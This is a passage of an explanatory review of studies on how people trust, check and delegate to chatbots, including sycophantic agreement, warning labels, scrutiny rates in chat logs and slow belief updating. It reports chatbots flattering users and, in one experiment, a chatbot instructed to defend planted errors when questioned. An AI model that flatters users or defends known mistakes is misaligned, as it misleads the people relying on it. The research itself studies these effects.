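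It is hard to measure how much people rely on a chatbot that agrees with them, because a person who guesses June and hears "June" gives the same final answer whether she follows the chatbot or ignores it. A common effect of flattery is that people who might have reconsidered their answer don't, and the switch fraction and the weight of advice would both miss this. To detect it, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't get the agreement, or a measure of how sure people are before and after the chatbot answers.

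### Less trust does not always mean less influence

Sixteen people in that early experiment used the flattering chatbot throughout and never learned the right answers. Fifteen of them said afterwards that its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, though they had gone along with it on every question.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar separation between trust and influence in their remaining experiment, with 801 people. They told some participants that a reply about an imagined conflict came from a person, and others that it came from an AI, though an AI had written all the replies. People trusted the supposed human more, rating its integrity about 1.1 points higher on a 0-to-7 scale. But a reply that took their side had about the same effect on how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the conflict, whether they thought it came from a person or an AI.

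Telling people that a chatbot flatters its users may not help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict, and it always took their side. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI, which had no detectable effect. A third group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

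The two explicit warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each reduced trust in its competence by 0.11. They did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection.

The two warnings may also have made people feel slightly less in the right. That feeling fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 drop in trust in the chatbot's competence. Only the drop in trust was statistically significant, but the effects are too similar in size to show that the warnings changed trust and not how right people felt. The data are also compatible with a drop of up to 0.2 in how right people felt, which is above the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. At most, the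 warnings had a much smaller effect than the chatbot's agreement, which in the earlier live chat had moved people by a full point compared with disapproval.

People who saw the warnings also felt just as understood by the chatbot. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's agreement may influence people partly through this feeling, which a warning about its accuracy or motives doesn't address. They propose changing the replies instead, for example by having the chatbot present other perspectives or ask questions before it gives an opinion.

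## How often do users check answers in everyday use?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions or the answers. In everyday use, people ask whatever they like and can check the answer in any way or not at all. Researchers have studied how often people check answers by surveying users, recording their clicks and reading their replies to chatbots.

### What people report and what they click

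Many people say they check AI answers. Warren and colleagues surveyed American AI users, who rated how often they double-check AI answers at an average of 3.41 out of 5. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which surveyed people in six countries, 33% of those who had seen AI-generated answers in their search results said they always or often click the links in them. In the institute's 2026 survey, according to Press Gazette, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original sources. The share was 56% in South Korea and 26% in Denmark.

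Recorded clicks are much rarer. TheWrap's *Google’s AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half* describes a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 people. People clicked a link in the AI summary on 1% of visits to results pages that had one. The surveys count people and Pew counted visits, but this difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If a third of people clicked a link on just one visit in five and everyone else never clicked, the rate would still be about 7%.

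Pew also found that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. The summaries may not have caused all of this difference, because Google may show them more often for simple questions that need no further reading.

People seem to open sources somewhat more often in chatbots, at least in studies. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that participants were most active with ChatGPT, hovering over about 22% of references and clicking about 12%. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), 394 people used a chatbot that showed its sources in different formats, and most never clicked one. People clicked most, 0.85 times on average, when they had to expand a list to see source details. When the details appeared on hover, people may have learned enough without clicking.

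### Half a million replies

A user who doubts an answer can also say so in the chat. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) looked for such replies in 98,007 real conversations from two collections. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from users who had agreed to have their data collected.

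Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs, and used a language model to sort the messages. A message counted as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation, for example "What is your source?". It counted as challenging if it disputed the answer or proposed a different one, and as accepting if the user carried on. They excluded pairs in which the answer made no checkable claim or the reply didn't engage with it. In the remaining 368,644 pairs, users checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time, a figure Biswas and Lin call the scrutiny rate.

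The rate is lower as a share of all answers. Users checked or challenged about 106,000 answers, or 22% of all the pairs. The pairs leave out answers that got no reply. If every conversation ended with one such answer, users visibly questioned about 18% of answers. Counting conversations in which someone asked one question and left would lower the figure further.

Labelling mistakes probably make the scrutiny rate too low. A human reviewer looked at 200 messages of each kind and agreed with 81% of the accepting labels, 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. If the model wrongly labelled a message as accepting, it either belonged with checking and challenging or should not have counted. Correcting the label raises the scrutiny rate either way. Based on the reviewer's figures, the true rate for qualifying pairs would be roughly 29% to 44%.

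The scrutiny rate doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. In WildChat, users questioned 20.1% of qualifying answers from a version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of those from a version of GPT-4o, a later and more capable model. People may have asked the newer model harder questions or become more demanding.

### What comes before a check or a challenge

Biswas and Lin also found that in 31.9% of qualifying pairs, the answer appealed to an outside authority, with phrases such as "research suggests", but only 1.33% of answers included a web address. Answers that appealed to an authority were hardly more likely than others to include a web address.

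The real gap is probably smaller. The software found appeals to authority by matching phrases, and a reviewer who looked at about 20 matches judged only 67% of them correct. At that rate, the 31.9% figure would fall to about 21%. The saved conversations can also lack links that users saw on the screen. Web addresses appeared in only 0.5% of the saved answers from Perplexity, a search service known for citing its sources.

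Biswas and Lin compared how users replied to different kinds of answer, adjusting for the topic, the model, the length of the answer and its position in the conversation. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the relative risk ratio for checking it, compared with accepting it, was 1.10. For example, if 100 users check an answer that expresses no uncertainty for every 700 who accept it, then 110 users check a similar answer that does express uncertainty for every 700 who accept it.

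| What the answer contained | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Appeal to an outside authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to check the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal of a request | 1.83 | 2.09 |

The link between expressed uncertainty and checking is small, although first-person hedges clearly made people more cautious in the controlled test with medical questions. The link may be small because the software counted any phrase such as "may be" as uncertainty. It found such phrases in 62% of Grok's answers, and users may barely notice wording that common.

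These ratios don't show that the wording caused the replies. A model may hedge more on difficult questions, which users would check more often anyway. Web addresses have high ratios for both checking and challenging, but a user who is already arguing may ask for a source, get a link in the next answer and continue the argument.

The features of an answer are also weak predictors of what its reader will do next. Biswas and Lin tested how well different kinds of information predicted users' replies, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Features of the answer scored 55%. The topic, type of request and position in the conversation scored 59%, and everything together scored 62%.

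Users' reactions varied by task. Users seeking technical help checked slightly more (1.08) and challenged less (0.86) when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. If a chatbot says that a faulty cable may be the problem, a user would naturally ask how to find out. Users looking for information checked more (1.83) and challenged much more (2.93) when the chatbot refused.

### Why scrutiny clusters in some conversations

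Users scrutinise answers far more in some conversations than in others. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying pairs, the tenth with the most scrutiny had rates of about 71% or more. This group included 14.0% of conversations about technical help and 12.4% of those in which users sought information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. This is unsurprising, since users can see whether a computer fix works, and a draft letter contains fewer claims to dispute.

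Users who had just checked an answer checked the next one 21.9% of the time, compared with 8.2% for users who had just accepted one. Users who had just challenged an answer challenged the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. Doubting one answer may make people doubt the next, or users may scrutinize answers more throughout some conversations.

To separate these explanations, Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, which removes any effect of one reply on the next but keeps the total amount of scrutiny the same. The difference shrank only from 13.6 points to 10.8 for checking and from 24.6 to 18.3 for challenging. Most of the repetition therefore comes from differences between conversations. The user may be wary, the subject may be difficult, or the chatbot may keep making mistakes, and the logs don't show which.

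### What chat logs leave out

A chat log contains what people typed, not what they believed or did elsewhere, so different reactions to an answer can look the same. If a chatbot tells three people that a museum opens at nine and each replies by asking how to get there, all three replies count as accepting the answer. This is so even if one person believes it, another doubts it but doesn't want to argue, and the third has already confirmed the time on the museum's website.

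Chat logs may not record most of the checking that people do. The most common methods that people reported to Warren and colleagues were looking for more information online, opening the chatbot's sources and seeing what other internet users had said. The least common were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots. About 39% of people said that a high-stakes subject prompts them to double-check, so they may be checking the most important answers outside the chat.

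A visible check may also achieve little, because when a user asks "Are you sure?", the system that made the claim also judges whether it is correct. Biswas and Lin did not measure whether the answers were right, so we can't tell from the scrutiny rate whether people questioned the answers that needed checking.

### Fewer questions about finished work

Checking outside the chat is especially important when the chatbot produces something people can use or test elsewhere. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in January 2026. Each conversation had several exchanges, and Anthropic used another version of Claude to record which of 11 behaviours appeared in it. The company considers these behaviours signs of skilled use.

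In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. The table shows how much more or less common some behaviours were in those conversations than in the rest.

| What users did | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
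| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Questioned the model's reasoning | −3.1 |

Users who wanted an artifact gave Claude more direction but questioned the result less. The drop in questioning is more surprising because they also refined the work more often, and across all the conversations, users who refined Claude's work were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who didn't. Part of that association may reflect length, since longer conversations give users more opportunities to do both.

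Anthropic offers three possible explanations for the drop. People may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished. They may care less about factual precision in some of these tasks, such as designing the look of an app. Or they may test the result elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

The last explanation is plausible for programs, because running a program partly checks it. A loan calculator that crashes is obviously faulty, but one that uses the wrong interest formula may appear to work. A document can't be tested this way, so comparing programs with documents would help to separate the explanations. If questioning fell just as much for documents, testing elsewhere would be a less convincing explanation.

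### Who checks when search is one click away

Researchers can also record checking outside the chat. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them an answer to each from a chatbot running GPT-4.1. The chatbot was wrong half the time. When the question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, for instance, it might answer the *Anopheles* mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress.

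Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. They had installed a browser extension that recorded which pages they visited. The researchers randomly assigned each person a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which gave the same answers with emojis, enthusiasm and a friendly closing line.

About 72% of people visited at least one outside page. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. People were not detectably more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong. Checking depended much more on the person than on the question, which suggests that the sceptical conversations in the chat logs may partly reflect users who tend to be sceptical.

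The 72% figure is probably much higher than the rate in ordinary life. Every question had a search button beside it, and participants knew that the extension was recording them. Yazan and colleagues report that most people who started the survey left after learning about the extension, so those who stayed may also have been unusual.

People who reported more trust in chatbots visited fewer outside pages and were more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people's existing trust affects whether they check. But they measured trust after the task, and people who had looked elsewhere were more likely to have discovered that the chatbot was often wrong. Checking may therefore have lowered their trust, even if low trust also led them to check.

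### What predicted a right answer

Participants' accuracy depended by far the most on whether the chatbot was right. Their odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when it was. Visiting ordinary web pages did not predict accuracy. That may be specific to these questions, because the researchers had looked for topics on which sources conflict and used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Participants who searched would often have found pages that seemed to confirm the mistake.

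Yazan and colleagues found that people who generally visited a larger number of other AI sources got more questions right, but a given person did no better on the questions for which she visited more of them than usual. The people who consult several AI tools may simply be better at this kind of task. The analysis therefore gives little support for their suggestion to check answers by consulting other AI sources.

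When the chatbot was wrong, people did better if they knew more about terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model". This knowledge did not predict whether they looked elsewhere, so it may have helped them judge what they found. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones, and were slightly less accurate overall.

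### How warmth acted

Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers or on their own accuracy, but when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version. Agreement could rise without a clear fall in accuracy because each question had three wrong options, so many people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer may have chosen another wrong one.

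Yazan and colleagues describe this as an indirect and subconscious influence on overreliance, because few participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining their decisions. When the chatbot was right, the warm version also increased the odds of agreement by a factor of about 1.9, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. That estimate is almost the same as the one for wrong answers, so warmth may have made people slightly more likely to agree whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Across all questions, the effect was smaller and not significant.

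### Behaviour that accompanies missed errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying by 77 people using a GPT-4 chatbot. These actions help show what people do with an answer once they have it, which records of pages visited don't. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task.

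Liu and colleagues planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and told it to defend them. For instance, according to the article, sneezing flushes out particles, but the chatbot's summary had "cells" instead. In the summary and trip tasks, they measured overreliance by how many planted errors remained in the participant's work. In the ranking task, they compared how well the participant did with and without the chatbot.

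They then divided the recordings into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar sequences of actions. From the groups with unusually high or low overreliance, they described five patterns:

- **Copying.** When planning the trip, people who kept more errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
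- **Reading first.** In the summary and the trip, some people who kept fewer errors began by reading the task closely. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high overreliance.
- **Going back to the chatbot.** In the ranking task, people with high overreliance returned to the chatbot's answer for each item. Those with low overreliance read it and then ranked several items on their own.
- **Editing.** When summarising, people with low overreliance changed individual words and phrases, while those with high overreliance moved large blocks of text.
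- **Hesitating.** In the ranking task, nine people with high overreliance paused for a long time, then questioned the chatbot but ended up accepting its answer.

Some of these links result partly from how the behaviour was measured. Anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors, so copying would be associated with more errors even if people read the text just as carefully. The patterns also came mostly from single tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour. They had too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

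The hesitation pattern is the most useful for interpreting chat logs. One participant sensibly objected to an answer that ranked matches highly, asking, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another said that he had explained his disagreement and the chatbot had convinced him. In a chat log, such replies would count towards the scrutiny rate, yet these people still relied heavily on the chatbot's wrong answers. They might have reached a better ranking if the chatbot had admitted its mistakes when questioned, but it had instructions not to.

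## How does one answer affect what people hand over next?

When a user finds out whether a chatbot's answer was right, she also learns something about the chatbot. She may ask it to explain her rental contract after it plans a good weekend in Lisbon, or decide not to let it work on her accounts after it miscounts the names on a guest list. The same chatbot does all these jobs, so she has to decide what to hand over after seeing it do only a few of them.

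People judge one another this way, and it usually works because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add. But a language model may succeed at something most people find hard and fail at something they find easy, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. Success on one task can be a poor guide even to other tasks in the same subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks that used the same dataset.

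### The human generalization function

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a human generalization function, which takes a model's answer to one question and gives a person's belief about whether the model will answer another correctly.

This function matters because people choose what to ask. A standard test gives every model the same questions, so a model that gets more of them right scores higher. In everyday use, accuracy also depends on which questions people hand over:

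*accuracy in use = sum over all questions of (share of use that goes to the question × 1 if the model answers it correctly, 0 if not)*

A better model gets more questions right, but it may also lead people to hand over questions it gets wrong. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user correctly works out that the first model can only do arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second can do all mathematics.

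Suppose she has 100 questions of each kind. She gives the first model only the arithmetic, and it gets all 100 right. She gives the second model all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right, or 67%. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question, yet it is less accurate on the questions she gives it. She gets 100 more right answers from the second model but also 100 wrong ones, so she is worse off using it only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her.

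Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples in an online survey to find out how people generalize. In each one, a person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

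In a pilot survey with randomly paired questions, most people didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and included more of those pairs in the survey. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified the one that did about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for predictions based only on whether the first answer was right.

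BERT's predictions also suggest that people learn more from a chatbot's mistakes than from its successes. Across 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance that someone would revise an estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, BERT predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but that a wrong answer might well make them doubt the chatbot's ability in chemistry.

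### Can a better model do worse in use?

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to estimate what people would expect of a model after seeing one answer, and compared those expectations with how eight real models performed. A model scores higher when people are confident about the questions it gets right and doubtful about the questions it gets wrong. To represent risky uses, such as medical advice, they gave more weight to the questions the model got wrong. The table shows scores for four of the eight models, out of a maximum of 1.

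| | Right and wrong answers weighted equally | Wrong answers weighted 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, and worst when wrong answers carried the heaviest weight. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because people become too confident in those models.

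The evidence for this reversal is weak. With the heaviest weight, the score mostly reflects how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong, which was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. People were thus about equally overconfident about each model's mistakes, and GPT-4 makes fewer of them. The score also averages everyone's beliefs, although a cautious user would hand over only questions she was very confident the model would get right. Finally, people in the survey judged unnamed models and didn't choose questions for any of these models, for which BERT supplied the estimates.

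Vafa and colleagues proved that a weaker model can be more accurate in use than a stronger one if people choose their questions in a certain way. This holds whenever the stronger model is at least as good on every question and neither model gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof doesn't show that real users choose questions that way.

### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people generalize by assuming that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI, a tendency they call human projection. Someone who thinks this way will take a mistake on an easy problem as a sign of very low ability and success on a hard problem as a sign of very high ability, as teachers reasonably do with students.

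Researchers tested this idea with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the adults. It failed about as often on the problems people found easy as on the hard ones.

Researchers paid 911 people for accurate estimates of how likely ChatGPT was to solve various problems. The average estimate was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But people overestimated ChatGPT on the easiest problems, putting its chances at about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, at 65%. Someone with these beliefs might give ChatGPT the easy problems and keep the hard ones, which would be a mistake if, like most people, they make more errors on hard problems.

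Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their estimate for another. In the regression, success on a typical hard problem raised the estimate by about 13 points more than success on an easy one. Failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. Both differences fit human projection, but the second is small. Human projection may not explain all of the first, because the problem people had to predict was always hard, and they may have thought success on another hard problem was more relevant.

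People also seem to expect an AI to make the choices a person would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict the decisions GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. Their average predictions were much closer to the choices other people made than to GPT-4o's choices. A user who delegates a decision may therefore be wrong about what the model will decide, as well as about how good it is at the task.

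### Handing over everything or nothing

Human projection, the assumption that problems hard for people are also hard for AI, can also affect how people divide work with AI. Suppose a manager thinks of ability as a single scale and sees an AI beat her staff at hard problems. She will conclude that it also beats them at easy ones, and give it both. If she sees it do worse than her staff at easy problems, she will take both kinds away from it. Dreyfuss and Raux proved that, in their model, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto AI never settles on giving it only one kind of problem, even when that would be best.

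In an experiment with 117 people, the best strategy was to divide the work between humans and an AI. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants assigned each of 60 practice problems to a human or the AI and then learned whether it had been solved. They then decided who should do ten more problems of each kind. Giving the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI would solve 14.4 of the 20 on average, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for humans alone.

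Some participants were introduced to the AI as "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and displayed its answers as if somebody were typing them. In this group, 34% gave Morgan all the problems and 55% divided them in the best way. Others read a description of the same AI as a black box, with no human features. In that group, 15% gave it all the problems and 73% divided them in the best way. The humanlike presentation seems to have made people more likely to assume that an AI better at hard problems was better at everything.

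The improvement in people's choices is less certain than the fall in the share who gave the AI everything. An earlier round, with 309 people, found the same fall but no increase in the share who divided the work best. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many people in that round misjudged which problems humans find hard, so in the second round they labelled each problem as grade-school or high-school level. The mistake also made little difference to the results, since people who gave the AI everything lost only about one solved problem in 20.

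### Strange mistakes put people off

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied mistakes by a real chatbot, Dewey, which answers questions about pregnancy and young children on the website ParentData. It finds the closest match in a library of answers that people have checked. Its typical mistake is to misunderstand the question and give a good answer to a different one. Suppose a parent asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be as useless as advice on the best brand of baby food, but much less strange, because a person might have misread the question that way.

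The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. One group saw useless answers that a person might have given, and the other saw strange ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds as equally unhelpful.

Trust fell 75% further after the strange mistakes than after the understandable ones, and estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further. At the end, participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 39% of the group that saw strange mistakes and 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, about six people (1.3%) in the first group and about 15 (3.3%) in the second used Dewey. Because so few people used it, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

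Both groups judged the same chatbot, so its quality can't explain the difference between them. Most of Dewey's answers were useful, and some parents may have given up a helpful tool because its mistakes looked bizarre. But Dewey searches a fixed library, while most chatbots write their own answers. Their strange mistakes might be a better guide than Dewey's to how they will do on the next question.

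### Beliefs carried from one task to the next

These experiments show how people generalize within a subject such as mathematics or parenting, but users of general-purpose chatbots also switch between unrelated tasks. Biswas and colleagues studied such switching in the three-task experiment mentioned earlier. Their 240 participants each checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten trials of each task. They randomized the order of the tasks and scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures.

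In each trial, participants either answered a question themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right. At the start of each new task, they made this estimate before seeing any of the AI's work on it.

People's estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. Those who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher than someone else's started the next task with an estimate 3 points higher on average. Some of this probably reflects general optimism about AI, which would raise a person's estimates on every task.

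Two further analyses help show how much is real carryover. Because the order was random, the AI's accuracy on the previous task was too. People who had just seen the AI get 90% right were estimated to begin the next task about 5 points more optimistic than people who had just seen it get 30% right. When the researchers compared each person only with herself, the carryover was close to zero and not statistically significant. That comparison tends to underestimate carryover, because people who start a task with high hopes also tend to finish it with them. Past experience with the AI therefore affects expectations on an unrelated task, but probably by less than the 3-in-10 figure suggests.

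Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational, which is too strict. If a user thinks a system that is good at one task is somewhat more likely to be good at another, her experience with the first task should influence her initial guess about the second. She would be wrong to give that experience too much weight, or to stick to her guess regardless of how the AI does on the new task.

### Updating at half the rate

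The experiment also measured how quickly people changed their minds within a task. It compared these changes with Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives.

Suppose a user's opinion of a chatbot is worth ten earlier answers, seven right and three wrong. She expects it to be right 70% of the time. She then sees ten new answers, of which five are right. By Bayes' rule, she should add the new answers to the old ones:

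*(7 + 5) ÷ (10 + 10) = 60%*

Her estimate should therefore fall by 10 points, to 60%. Biswas and colleagues found that people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required (0.52 of the correct step). At that rate, her estimate falls by only about 5 points, to about 65%. If she gets 62% of such questions right on her own, she should answer the next one herself, but she delegates it because she still thinks the chatbot is better than she is.

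One such decision does her little harm, but she may repeat it many times. If half of the chatbot's answers continue to be right, a user who follows Bayes' rule will stop delegating after about eight answers. A user who always revises her beliefs at half that rate will stop after about 40. On the questions in between, she will make about four more mistakes than she would have made alone.

Slow updating can also make people delegate too little. If all ten new answers had been right, the user's estimate should have risen to 85% (17 ÷ 20), but if it rose only half as far, it would reach 77.5%. A user who is right 80% of the time on her own would then keep a task that she should hand over.

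To apply Bayes' rule to people, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held her first opinion, so they asked what she would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right and if it turned out to be wrong. Participants' beliefs then moved about half as far as their own predictions implied. They may have been slow to learn, or they may have overestimated how much a single answer would sway them. The main estimate uses fewer than half of the trials because many predictions were missing or inconsistent, but looser rules for including data gave similar estimates (0.47 to 0.49).

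Slow updating may be consistent with algorithm aversion, in which people turn away from a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes. The estimate combines reactions to right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether people reacted more strongly to the wrong ones.

Participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, which chatbot users seldom do except in tasks such as programming, where they can run the code. In the study by Jones, Wong and colleagues, people without such feedback couldn't tell a helpful adviser from a consistently wrong one.

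### Belief in the AI and belief in oneself

People's estimates of the AI's accuracy predicted what they delegated. Among people who were equally confident in themselves, rating the AI 10 points higher went with about 21% higher odds of delegating. The link was strongest for grammar and weakest for questions about pictures, which people delegated more anyway.

People who were more confident in themselves tended to delegate less. Among people with the same opinion of the AI, those who were 10 points more confident in themselves had about 14% lower odds of delegating. Self-confidence also predicted less delegation when the researchers left beliefs about the AI out of the analysis. It did not clearly predict the first decision in each task, which people made before seeing any results.

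This means that people can give a chatbot more or less work without changing their opinion of it. A user who has just made an embarrassing mistake in a spreadsheet may hand over the next spreadsheet even though she doubts the chatbot as much as before. This also helps explain why two people can see the same answer and act differently afterwards. People also differ in how willing they are to trust automation in general. Those who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of this willingness gave first estimates of the AI's accuracy that were 8.4 points higher on average.

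### Do mistakes on easy tasks cost more?

If people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too, mistakes on easy tasks should make them less willing to use it than mistakes on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 people who could lose money by misjudging the AI.

Participants first watched ten demonstrations of an AI tool that draws diagrams from written descriptions. The simplest diagram was a chain of three items, and the most complex had seven items and a feature such as a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. The failures were all on the simplest diagrams for some participants and all on the most complex for others.

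Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid it and used the tool only if their bid was at least as high. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth. The last column of the table shows the chance of success at which each average bid would break even.

| Failures seen | Successes seen | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the bid |
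|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 of 10 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

People bid less after seeing more failures, but only slightly. The tool's success rate fell by 40 points from the first row to the last, while the chance of success implied by the bids fell by only 12. This would fit the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found. But bids may also have been low because participants disliked risk, or because they had to write the descriptions themselves and doubted they could do it well.

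The average bid was $0.23 after the tool failed on simple diagrams and $0.25 after it failed on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had also expected the penalty for easy mistakes to grow when the tool made several, but they found no sign of this.

### Why the results differ

Dreyfuss and Raux found that mistakes on easy tasks do more damage than mistakes on hard ones. In an earlier study by Papenmeier and colleagues, which Anthis and colleagues cite, people also thought a predictive model was less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy.

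The two experiments may disagree less than they seem to. In the mathematics experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered people's estimates by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. On a $0.50 reward, 5 points is worth 2.5 cents. The diagram experiment could not rule out a penalty of that size, because its margin of error extends to roughly three cents. A three-cent penalty would be about as large as the effect of seeing two more failures, so the experiment doesn't show that people are indifferent to easy mistakes.

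The studies also differ in that the mathematics experiment measured beliefs, while the diagram experiment measured what people would pay. Participants in the diagram experiment also rated how useful they expected AI to be, before and after the tasks, and the change in these ratings did depend on which diagrams the tool had failed on. Easy mistakes may therefore affect people's opinions of AI more than their use of it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because strange mistakes affected a decision too, making parents less likely to choose the link to Dewey.

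Anthis and colleagues suggest that people mind odd mistakes less when they can see a pattern in them. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, even though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In the diagram experiment, the demonstrations ran roughly from simplest to most complex or the other way round, so the failures came together and the pattern was easy to spot. The parents saw two bizarre answers with no obvious pattern and couldn't predict when the next one would come. To test this explanation, the researchers propose an experiment in which the errors are random or depend on something people are unlikely to notice.

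Familiarity with AI may matter too. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five failures on complex ones. People who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they already expected AI to make odd mistakes.

Finally, the average bid may hide some of what people learned. Someone who notices that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, so her average may hardly change. Averaging the bids for simple and complex diagrams separately would show whether people had learned which tasks to hand over.

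## How do prompts and answers lead people to hand over personal decisions?

People also ask chatbots questions that have no correct answer, such as whether to move in with a partner or how to tell a parent bad news. Researchers can study how much of these decisions users hand over by looking at how they ask. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) study oracle use, their term for asking a chatbot to supply the interpretation, judgement, decision or script on a subjective personal matter. Users can instead ask for information or help and then reach their own conclusion.

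### "What should I do?" and "What are my options?"

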